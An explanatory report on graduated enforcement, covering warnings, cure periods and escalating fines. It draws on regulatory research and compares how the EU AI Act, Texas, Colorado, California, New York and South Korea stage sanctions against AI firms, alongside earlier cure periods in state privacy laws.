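# Graduated enforcement of AI rules: cure periods, warnings and escalating sanctions

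## What graduated enforcement is and how its effects are measured

Under graduated enforcement, a regulator responds more severely as a breach continues or recurs. A firm that breaks a rule for the first time typically receives a warning or time to fix the problem. If it continues or repeats the breach, it faces fines and may eventually lose its permission to operate. Environmental and workplace safety agencies have worked this way for decades, and several recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI) use the same steps. Those laws have little record so far, so most of the evidence on whether the method works comes from the enforcement of environmental, workplace safety and data protection rules.

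### The usual steps

The regulator first advises firms on what the rule requires, through an inspector or a guidance document, before alleging any breach. It then warns a firm that appears to be in breach, often by letter, without imposing a penalty. The warning may set a date for correction, and the regulator takes no further action if the firm meets it. If the firm misses the date, the regulator fines it, and imposes a larger fine if the breach continues or returns. The final steps are suspending a licence or product and then imposing a permanent ban. Few regulators hold all of these powers, and most reserve the right to skip the early steps when a breach is serious.

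Norway's pollution authority enforces its permits mostly through warnings, which sit low on this scale. *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) describes the authority's standard procedure. When an inspection finds that a firm has breached its permit, the authority sends a letter that sets out the breach and the possible sanctions. Except in extraordinarily severe cases, only firms that stay in breach after the letter face prosecution. The authority could seek plant closure, confiscation of profits, fines and imprisonment, but it hardly ever does.

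Laws also give firms extra time in ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a rule requires companies, from 1 January, to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. Under a cure period, a company that receives a notice from the regulator in March has 30 days from the notice to comply and avoid a fine. Under a grace period, the duty starts on 1 January, but no company is fined for breaches before 1 July, whether or not the regulator has written to it. With an extended deadline, the legislature moves the start date to the following January, and companies have no duty until then.

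A cure period starts only when the regulator notices a violation, unlike a grace period or an extended deadline, which ends on a known day. A company that nobody inspects can therefore leave off a required label for years and still get its full 30 days to fix it. Some statutes require the regulator to offer a cure period (a mandatory cure), while others let it decide whether to offer one (a discretionary cure).

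### When it pays to comply

Whether such leniency weakens a rule depends on why firms obey rules at all. The simplest account comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. In his account a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a firm that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, this reduces to a condition for compliance:

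C ≤ p × F

Here C is the cost of complying, p the probability of a penalty and F the size of the penalty. Suppose a rule costs $20,000 to follow and a violator has a one-in-ten chance of a $100,000 fine. The expected fine is $10,000, so the firm violates. Doubling either the probability or the fine would raise the expected fine to the cost of complying. Doubling the fine is cheaper for the state, since a higher probability requires more police, judges and juries. Becker also reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the probability of a penalty than to its severity, which in his framework would mean that offenders prefer risk.

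In this formula, p is the probability of a penalty, which is lower than the probability of detection whenever some detected firms go unpunished. If every first detection brings only a warning letter, p is zero for any firm that has not yet received one. A firm of the kind Becker describes would then avoid the cost of compliance until the letter came, and comply just before the cure period ended. Nyborg and Telle raise this problem, asking why a firm that knows it will get a second chance should comply before the warning.

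The economist Winston Harrington pointed out in 1988 that American plants seldom faced inspections or fines, yet were generally believed to comply most of the time. He suggested this was because regulators watch firms with bad records more closely. But factors other than cost and deterrence also affect compliance. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists failure to understand the law and loss of belief in it among the causes of non-compliance, alongside cost and weak deterrence.

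The most obvious omission is ignorance of the rules. Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, cites a survey of Danish livestock farmers in which those who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28 percent higher than those who did not. This may be because conscientious farmers read more about the rules. But he also cites American evidence that facilities under more complicated hazardous-waste rules break them more often, which suggests that ignorance is a cause of violations.

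Some organizations also break rules because they are unable to comply. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes church and charitable nursing homes that give the best care they can but fall below the legal standard in a financial crisis, which a fine does not help resolve.

The fieldwork behind the same book provides evidence on reputation and duty. Executives whose companies had been through public scandals cared deeply about the bad publicity, even though it seldom hurt profits much. For-profit nursing homes in places where the regulator never prosecuted often agreed to costly improvements. Managers told the researchers they did so because it was the law or because the inspector was right about what was best for residents. The homes' spending is stronger evidence than these answers, which may not have been candid.

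Penalties still matter. In every study Shimshack reviewed that compared regulation with other influences on environmental behaviour, regulation had more influence than any other single factor. The two findings are compatible if most firms are willing to comply but watch what happens to those that are not. Chester Bowles, who worked in the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey if the threat to the 5 percent was credible. These figures are an administrator's impressions and should not be applied to other industries, but much of the case for graduated enforcement assumes that firms divide in roughly this way.

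### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite gave graduated enforcement its standard form, a pyramid in which the width of each layer represents its share of enforcement activity. Persuasion is the broad base. The layers above it are, in ascending order, warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of a licence (or closure of the plant) and permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up a layer when the one below fails and moves back down when the firm reforms. A second pyramid applies to whole industries. The state first lets an industry regulate itself, then imposes progressively stricter rules if the industry abuses that privilege.

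Graduated enforcement follows the logic of tit-for-tat in a repeated game. The political scientist John Scholz modelled the regulator and the firm as players who both do better over time from mutual cooperation than from mutual hostility, but who can each gain in any one round by exploiting the other. The regulator does well by cooperating until the firm cheats, punishing it at once, and forgiving it when it complies again. Ayres and Braithwaite added that the same strategy suits firms that do not calculate like this. A manager who sees herself as responsible takes an opening threat as an insult, and may stop doing things that no inspector could have forced her to do.

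They also had practical reasons for starting mildly. Persuasion is cheap, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than in mines. When punishment is routine, firms in an industry learn to pool their legal defences and look for loopholes, which the state then closes with ever more specific rules. Where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, the regulator has to rely on persuasion anyway. The regulator can also rarely tell in advance which firms are willing to comply, because the same firm can behave well one month and badly the next.

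Nyborg and Telle add an argument that relies on firms making mistakes rather than on their goodwill. In their model, prosecution costs money and the regulator's budget is fixed, so the threat of a heavy penalty is credible only while few firms violate. In their example, 1,000 firms each face a compliance cost of $20,000, and each dollar the regulator spends on a case produces two dollars of penalty. The regulator then needs a little over $10,000 to make violation unprofitable for one firm. If all 1,000 violate together, it needs over $10 million, and with less than that every firm finds the penalty cheaper than compliance and keeps violating. A run of accidental breaches could tip an industry from widespread compliance into widespread violation. Warnings guard against this because firms that broke the rules by accident correct themselves without using up the prosecution budget. The model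 assumes that the regulator inspects every firm in every period and always spots a breach, and Nyborg and Telle accept that warnings may be less useful where detection is the main difficulty.

A regulator needs the middle layers of the pyramid because a single devastating sanction is not a credible threat on its own. An agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air cannot plausibly threaten to do so over a minor breach, and firms know this. The middle layers also help the regulator deal with delay. A firm that expects to bargain with its regulator gains by holding out, since it postpones the cost and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that simple tit-for-tat does not solve this problem, and they propose moving a firm up the pyramid for holding out.

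That remedy works only if the upper layers of the pyramid are a real threat, and Ayres and Braithwaite have thin evidence for this. Among 96 Australian regulators, one group had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or halting oil production, and almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite read this as a sign that severe powers let regulators rely on persuasion, but granted that the data could not show how effective the agencies were. An outside observer can't tell whether a power goes unused because firms fear it or because the agency has lost the nerve to use it. They also acknowledge a gap in the theory, since a firm that cares only about profit and meets the regulator only once will cheat whenever persuasion comes first. Braithwaite's later summary, *Responsive regulation*, treats starting at the bottom of the pyramid as a presumption and ranks flexible listening to those involved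 above the pyramid.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

An enforcement action can affect both the firm that receives it (specific deterrence) and firms that only see or hear of it (general deterrence). To measure either effect, a researcher has to know what the firms would have done without the action, and ordinary enforcement records are a poor guide to that.

The effects of inspections are hard to measure because inspectors do not choose firms at random. Levine (2012) explained in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, that many inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, follow an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore often have more injuries than others, so a simple comparison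 makes inspections look harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection makes inspections look more effective than they are, because injury rates usually fall soon after an exceptionally bad year whether or not anyone visits.

Counts of violations are also hard to interpret, because regulators learn of violations only where somebody looks, and enforcement changes how hard people look. In the late 1980s, OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Judged by those records alone, the fines would have appeared to cause injuries. Levine and his colleagues used workers' compensation claims instead, because an inspection gives firms no new reason to record those differently.

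The last difficulty matters most for cure periods. Suppose nine in ten firms that receive a warning correct the breach in time. We would expect that figure if nearly all firms obey the rule and a few slip up, but also if nearly all ignore it until they are warned. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, makes the related point that specific deterrence will look large if firms put off complying until a warning comes. To separate the two cases, a researcher needs to know how firms that received no warning behave, and whether the corrected firms still comply a year or two later.

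### What each kind of study can show

Random selection is the best way to deal with the problem of untypical firms. California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random, and Levine and two colleagues compared 409 of them with 409 similar firms the agency had not chosen. The inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The same team later studied a federal lottery covering 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures, in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, reports a smaller effect. Selected workplaces had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep people off work, and a gap that large would occur by chance about seven times in a hundred even if inspections had no effect (p = 0.07). Only about 80 percent of the selected workplaces were inspected, and 24 percent of the others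 were inspected within the next three years, so the comparison probably understates the effect of an inspection.

Both lotteries compare inspection with no inspection, so they cannot separate the effects of the advice, the order to correct and the fine. They also measure only specific deterrence, the effect on the inspected firms themselves. If unselected firms also grew more careful because they knew of the lottery, the measured effect would shrink.

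Telle came closer to separating the parts with a small experiment that Norway's environmental agency ran as part of its normal work, without the firms knowing. An audit substantially raised a firm's later compliance, but announcing more frequent audits had no effect. He links the second result to the agency's heavy use of warnings. Becker's condition suggests why, since a higher chance of inspection deters firms little if the inspection leads only to a warning letter.

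Natural experiments use a change that happened for other reasons, such as a new law. Shimshack describes one by Sarah Stafford, who followed 8,411 American facilities that generate hazardous waste through a ten- to twentyfold rise in the maximum fines. The probability of a violation fell by about 15 percent. Because such a change can affect a whole industry, natural experiments can measure general deterrence, which the lotteries miss. However, Stafford's figures combine it with specific deterrence and may also include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Surveys are a more direct way to study general deterrence. When Oregon's environmental department questioned 450 companies, 38 percent said they had made changes after hearing of an inspection elsewhere, but companies have reason to give their regulator a flattering answer.

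To study policies that nobody has tried, researchers build structural models. They use past behaviour to estimate what firms gain by violating and how they respond to risk, then calculate what the same firms would do under different rules. Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026), in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, did this with records of 7,379 Texas plants. They calculate that, among firms with several plants, aiming extra inspections at plants with bad records would cut the social cost of pollution, as implied by the regulator's own priorities, by 55.3 percent compared with ignoring those records. They assume that firms weigh the gains from negligence against present and future penalties, and that the regulator announces a policy and sticks to it. The model therefore has the same omissions as Becker's condition and does not account for firms that violate from ignorance.

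Agencies' own counts of inspections, letters and fines are the most plentiful but weakest evidence of enforcement's effects. They show that an agency was active and which steps it used. If a regulator issues half as many fines as last year, it may have improved compliance, lost inspectors, or started sending letters instead. Shimshack contrasts such counts with measures of actual discharges, which are direct evidence of whether firms pollute less.

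## How AI laws stage warnings, corrections and fines

AI laws combine these steps in very different ways. Texas must give every firm 60 days to correct a breach before it can sue. Colorado will have a similar rule from January 2027, but firms that break the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this protection. The European Union's AI Act gives firms no right to a cure period, though regulators can start with talks and accept binding promises. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover only the most advanced AI models, have no warning stage. South Korea's AI Basic Act relies largely on orders to correct a breach, and the government has suspended fines for at least the first year.

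The AI Act has two rows in the table below because it treats general-purpose models separately from the AI systems that firms build with them.

| Law | Who enforces | First step | Cure right | Maximum fine | Repeat or continuing breach | Power to halt a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | Informal talks, then an information request | None, but the Commission may accept binding commitments | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duration affects the fine; no set increase for repeats | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
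| EU AI Act: AI systems | AI Office for some systems, national authorities for most | Information request or investigation | None, but the AI Office may accept binding commitments | 7% or €35 million for banned practices; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches | AI Office can add daily penalties | Regulators can restrict, withdraw or recall a system |
| Texas | Attorney general | Demand for information after a complaint, then written notice | Mandatory, 60 days, no expiry | $200,000 per violation; $40,000 a day if it continues | Daily penalties; repeat violators keep the cure right | Court injunction; loss of a state licence |
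| Colorado (from 1 January 2027) | Attorney general | Notice of violation | 60 days if the attorney general thinks a cure possible; ends in 2030 | $20,000 per violation | Repeat violators can lose the cure right | Court injunction |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | Lawsuit | None | $1 million per violation | No higher cap | No agency power to withdraw a model |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Attorney general | Lawsuit | None | $1 million for a first violation | Cap rises to $3 million | No agency power to withdraw a model |
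| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Investigation, then an order to correct | No fixed period | 30 million won (about $20,000), suspended until at least January 2027 | Ignoring an order can itself bring a fine | Ministry can order a firm to stop a breach |

### General-purpose models in the EU

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models advanced enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk must also address the risk of large-scale harm, for instance from cyberattacks or a loss of human control. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, which gave providers a one-year grace period. Providers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have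 until August 2027 to comply.

On its help site for the act, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as a first tool of choice for the AI Office, the Commission department in charge. The AI Office held these talks throughout the grace period and planned to continue or even intensify them afterwards. It may use its formal powers when talks are not sufficient. The act allows the AI Office to talk first but does not require it to.

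The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request documents or information from a provider. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, in the Commission's online edition, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The provider must answer, and the Commission can fine it for refusing even if its model meets every other rule.

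When the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself. Article 92 also lets it run tests to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the rules of procedure, lets the Commission demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and all the access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

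Article 93 lets the Commission request corrections from a provider, which can mean complying with its basic duties, reducing a systemic risk, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request. It can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The article attaches no such condition to a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

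Fines for model providers can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €10 billion could owe up to €300 million. Article 101 requires the Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. These factors do not include earlier breaches, so the act does not require a higher fine for a second offence, though the Commission could still treat one as graver.

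Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. This is not a cure period, because a provider that corrects the problem in that time can still be fined for the time it was in breach.

Binding commitments are the nearest equivalent to a cure. During talks with the AI Office, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to reduce that risk. The Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. As with a discretionary cure, the regulator decides whether to allow this. Unlike a cure, a commitment can close the case before the provider has fixed the problem, but the Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks the commitment.

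The Commission can also fine a provider for a breach without first requesting a correction. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets it order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and an initial assessment points to a breach.

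On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal information requests. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers that the AI Office expects providers to have already written their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the EU's voluntary code of practice or met the code's aims another way. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he saw the requests from their side. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

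The AI Office titled each letter "Simple request for information". Under the act's rules on AI systems, a firm may decline to answer a simple request, but model providers may not decline a request under Article 91. The letters are still an early step, because the Commission can request information to check compliance without alleging a breach. No fine under the model rules is known so far.

### AI systems in the EU

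An AI system is a product such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces the rules now in force for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's internal privacy regulator, covers systems that EU institutions use.

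Three groups of rules have different starting dates:

- **Banned practices.** The ban on eight practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, took effect in February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists a ninth, which covers systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026.
- **Transparency.** Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI, and AI-generated content has had to carry a machine-readable mark. Providers of systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.
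- **High-risk systems.** The rules for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, originally August 2026 and August 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It extended the deadlines rather than granting a grace period, so regulators have no breach to warn firms about until the new dates.

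The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market on those dates only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation calls this a grace period, but it has no end date for private firms' other systems unless their design changes significantly. New units of the same model also qualify if the firm lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline.

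The same regulation sets out how the AI Office handles the systems it supervises. The AI Office can ask a firm for information by simple request or by a formal decision that obliges the firm to answer. During an inspection, it can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms. It can open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. A national authority with well-founded suspicions can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will.

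If the AI Office concludes that the firm is in breach, it first sends preliminary findings and then issues a decision. Where relevant, the decision orders the firm to comply within a reasonable period. It can also impose a fine, so the firm may have to pay for its past conduct even if it meets the deadline. Until the decision, any firm under investigation can try to end the case by offering commitments, including one whose system poses no systemic risk. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, with the firm's name.

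A firm that ignores an order faces a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, could owe up to €500,000 for each day. Article 101 refers to periodic penalties for model providers but sets no rate.

If a national authority finds a breach in a system that presents a risk, it orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. If the firm does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system. Member states write their own penalty rules within the limits of the act and may include warnings, so the early steps can differ between countries.

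The act's general penalty article allows fines of up to 7 percent of turnover or €35 million for banned practices. The limit is 3 percent or €15 million for most other breaches, and 1 percent or €7.5 million for misleading a regulator. For large companies the limit is whichever amount is higher, and for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower.

The Commission had used another law against an AI product before these powers began. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the case concerned sexually explicit images on the platform and X's AI tool, Grok.

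### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code, took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, it bans developing or deploying AI systems to encourage suicide or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue under it.

Investigations start with a complaint through the attorney general's website. The attorney general can then demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs and known limitations, and of the safeguards the firm uses after release. *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, an analysis by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, finds it unclear whether the attorney general can make such demands without a complaint.

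An attorney general who concludes that a firm has broken the law must notify it in writing and identify the provisions at issue. The firm then has until the 60th day to cure the violation and submit a written statement that it has:

- cured the alleged violation;
- provided supporting documents that show how it did so; and
- made any changes to its internal policies needed to reasonably prevent further violations.

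If the firm does all this in time, the attorney general cannot sue, and the firm pays nothing for the period before the cure. Nyborg and Telle warned about this situation, in which a firm has no financial reason to comply before the notice arrives. The statute sets no expiry date for the right to cure. It also lets firms keep the right if they have used it before or broke the law on purpose, even though many of its bans apply only to intentional conduct.

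The 60-day wait applies to every lawsuit under the chapter, including those that seek a court order to stop the violation and those over violations that cannot be cured. Texas therefore must wait two months after notice before it can use this law to halt a dangerous system, whereas the European Commission can take urgent measures against a model before it opens proceedings.

After the 60 days, the penalty depends on the kind of violation. A firm faces $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation it did not cure and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. The court decides whether a violation is curable, and the statute does not define "curable" or "incurable". A violation that continues costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day, so 100 days could cost between $200,000 and $4 million. A firm that breaches its written statement to the attorney general faces the same $10,000 to $12,000 penalty as one that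 leaves a curable violation uncorrected.

The highest step is the loss of a licence. A state agency that licenses the firm can suspend or revoke its licence and impose a penalty of up to $100,000, but only after a finding that the firm violated the chapter and a recommendation from the attorney general.

The statute does not require the attorney general to publish notices or count cures, so the public may never learn of a case that ends within the 60-day cure period.

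### Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will replace the state's earlier AI law on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Deployers will have to tell people that they use such a system. After a decision that harms someone's interests, deployers will have 30 days to explain the system's role and must also offer human review on request where commercially reasonable.

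The act gives a firm 60 days from receiving a notice of violation to cure the violation. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* summarises this as a right that the attorney general must honour unless the violation was knowing or repeated. However, the statute requires the attorney general to issue a notice only if he or she considers a cure possible, so the attorney general has discretion over which violations qualify.

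The attorney general must be able to show that a firm is a knowing or repeat violator before denying it a cure period on that ground. The act does not define "repeatedly", so it is unclear whether two breaches of different duties would count, or two breaches years apart. Unlike the Texas statute, the act also does not list what a firm must submit to prove a cure.

A court may still reduce the penalty if the attorney general discovers another violation during a lawsuit and the firm corrects it within 60 days of written notice.

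The act takes its fines from the Colorado Consumer Protection Act by treating a violation as a deceptive trade practice. The maximum is $20,000 for each violation, and violations involving different consumers count separately, so a practice that affects many people can become expensive. The legislature has budgeted for only 0.4 of a full-time post to carry out the new law in the fiscal year that ends in June 2027.

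Unlike Texas, Colorado will collect figures on its cure periods. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cure periods the office offered, how many of those firms missed, and how many cases involved violations that the office considered incurable. These figures will show how often a notice leads to a correction, but not whether firms had put off complying until they received one.

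The cure right ends on 1 January 2030, after which the attorney general can sue without notice. The reporting duty is in the same subsection and expires with it. Only the January 2028 and January 2029 reports are due before then, so the state will have at most two years of data to help it decide whether to renew the cure right.

### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to large developers of the most advanced models. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. As enacted in 2025, the act lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and this cap does not rise for repeat violations. The attorney general may warn a company before suing, but the act does not require a warning or a chance to correct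 the breach.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and adds a higher penalty cap for repeat violators. The cap is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the fines are graduated, so a company can face a large penalty for its first violation. The legislature originally passed caps of $10 million and $30 million, then agreed with the governor in December 2025 to lower them.

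South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate a firm and order it to stop or correct a violation, and a firm that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won. The ministry can also fine firms directly for some breaches, such as failing to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI. For most other duties, including those on safety, it can fine a firm only after the firm has ignored an order, so firms get a chance to correct these breaches even though the act contains no formal cure period.

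The government also promised a grace period of at least a year for fines, so the first fine could come no earlier than late January 2027. The fines will be small. By Becker's condition, a single fine of about $20,000 would not deter a firm that saves more than that by breaking the law, even if the firm were certain to be fined.

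## Cure periods in privacy law

The cure periods in the Texas and Colorado AI laws closely resemble those in earlier state privacy laws, which have a longer record. From July 2020 until the end of 2022, California had to give businesses 30 days to correct a privacy violation before it could sue them. From July 2023 until the end of 2024, Connecticut gave them 60 days. In both states, most businesses that received a notice of violation made changes. But researchers who surveyed websites found many that did not follow California's law, both while businesses had the right to cure violations and after that right ended.

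### From notice to verification

Many cases in Connecticut began with public information. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024), the office read companies' privacy policies and tested the links and forms customers use to exercise their rights. It also followed up complaints and news stories. If the attorney general decided that a company could cure a violation, the office sent a notice and could sue only if the company did not cure it within 60 days.

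The first ten notices about privacy policies went to companies in fields such as retail, fitness and home improvement. Some policies left out customers' rights under the new law. Others had broken links, or wrongly suggested that customers would normally have to pay to make a request. Several companies corrected these faults quickly, and some improved parts of their policies that the notices had not mentioned. One company argued that it was too small to be covered by the law, but made the changes anyway because it hoped to grow.

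Checking the corrections was harder. Every case in the first six months required further correspondence, and several companies had fixed only some of the faults. The office said it was too early to know how many had fully cured their violations. Counting the companies that responded in time would therefore have overstated compliance.

California also let consumers notify businesses of possible violations. In July 2021 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, launched an online tool that drafted an email for consumers to send to any business without a clear "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link. The law blog Regulatory Oversight reports that such an email could start the 30-day period that had to pass before the attorney general could sue. Consumers could in principle have notified far more businesses than his staff could. But the office did not explain which emails would start the period, according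 to Duball's *California attorney general offers CCPA enforcement update, launches reporting tool*.

### Why a guaranteed cure rewards waiting

Suppose that complying with a rule costs a firm $200,000 a year. The regulator has a 10 percent chance of detecting a violation in any year, and the fine is $5 million. Without a cure right, the expected fine for a year of violation is $500,000. That is more than the cost of complying, so a firm that cares only about money complies.

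If the firm has a right to cure and knows that it can always correct the violation in time, detection leads only to a notice. The expected fine is then zero, and would remain zero even if the legislature raised the fine to $50 million.

The firm's best choice is to wait for the notice. With a 10 percent chance of detection each year, the notice takes ten years to arrive on average (1 ÷ 0.1), and the firm saves $2 million in that time. There is a 35 percent chance that the notice will take longer than ten years (0.9^10). More inspections would shorten the wait, but the firm would still gain by waiting. With a 50 percent chance of detection each year, it would wait two years on average.

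A regulator can remove this gain and still keep the cure right by recovering the economic benefit of the delay. It waives the fine if the firm corrects the violation in time, but charges the firm whatever it saved by complying late. The charge grows with the delay, so it is small for most honest mistakes. A firm that slipped up for a month would owe about $17,000. A firm that received its notice after ten years would owe $2 million plus interest, so it would have gained nothing by waiting.

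The regulator has to estimate the savings, which is easier when a firm has skipped an audit than when it has earned money from data it should not have sold. It also can't charge firms that it never finds. If the firm in the example sells its product for only five years, there is a 59 percent chance that it never receives a notice and keeps the $1 million it saved. Deterring a firm that expects to escape requires a penalty on top of the savings, which a guaranteed cure right rules out.

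Connecticut's attorney general could ask a court to make a company give up its gains from a violation only if the company had failed to cure it. A company that waited for its notice and then complied within 60 days kept those gains.

### How the terms change the incentive

Under a discretionary cure, the firm can't be sure of escaping the fine. Its expected fine becomes:

p × r × F

Here r is the probability that the regulator refuses to offer a cure, p is the probability of detection, and F is the fine. In the example, the firm complies if it expects at least a 40 percent chance of refusal, since 0.1 × 0.4 × $5 million is $200,000. Because the cure is uncertain, the size of the fine matters again, and a 10 percent chance of refusal would be enough if the fine were $20 million.

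Connecticut's rule was partly discretionary, like the one in Colorado's AI law, because the attorney general did not have to offer a cure for violations he considered incurable. The exception matters because some harm is permanent. Although a company can quickly rewrite its privacy policy, it cannot take back data it has already sold.

The length of the cure period has little effect on a firm that deliberately waits for a notice before complying. In the example, extending the period from 30 to 60 days saves the firm about $16,000, compared with the $2 million it saves on average before the notice arrives. The length matters more to firms that want to comply, because 30 days may be enough to reword a web page but not to rebuild the software that shares customers' data.

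A firm's incentive to comply depends heavily on whether it can use the cure right more than once. If it can use the right only once, it faces the $500,000 expected fine from then on and has reason to stay in compliance. If it can use the right again, as in Texas, it can correct the violation, stop complying, and go another ten years on average before the next notice.

Connecticut treats repeat violations more strictly under a separate law, which requires companies to report data breaches within 60 days of discovering them. The Connecticut Attorney General's office has sent dozens of warning letters about late reports, according to its *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025). A company that reports late again after a warning may face a higher penalty, because the office can treat the second delay as wilful.

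If the right to cure has an expiry date, a firm that would otherwise wait for a notice has a reason to comply by that date. California and Connecticut gave businesses this leniency only while their laws were new. California ended its right to cure after two and a half years of enforcement, and Connecticut after one and a half.

### California before and after 2023

In July 2021, after a year of enforcement, Bonta announced that 75 percent of the businesses that had received a notice had changed their practices within 30 days. The other 25 percent were still within their 30 days or under investigation. He said his office had sent "quite a few" notices but gave no number. His office published 27 examples without naming the companies. ZwillGen's *First Year of CCPA Enforcement is Dominated by the “Cure” Period* (2021) found no public fines in that first year.

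Some of the businesses that had not responded still had days left, so the response rate among businesses whose time had run out must have been higher than 75 percent. But the figure counts businesses that acted, which could include some that made only partial corrections like those in Connecticut. Darren Abernethy, a privacy lawyer whom Duball quotes, called the update "interesting but incomplete" because it did not confirm whether the office had finished any investigations.

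Surveys of websites from the same period give a less favourable picture. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (Charatan and Birrell, 2023) summarises several. One team followed 500 leading websites through the first year of enforcement. Links for opting out of the sale of personal data became more common, but many sites that needed a link still had none, and others had designs that discouraged people from using it. In 2022 another team tested 464 sites with Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells every site the user visits not to sell their data. Only 12 percent of the sites respected it, although Bonta's office had said the previous year that covered businesses must do so. Violations can evidently be widespread among businesses that have not received a notice, even when most of those that receive one respond.

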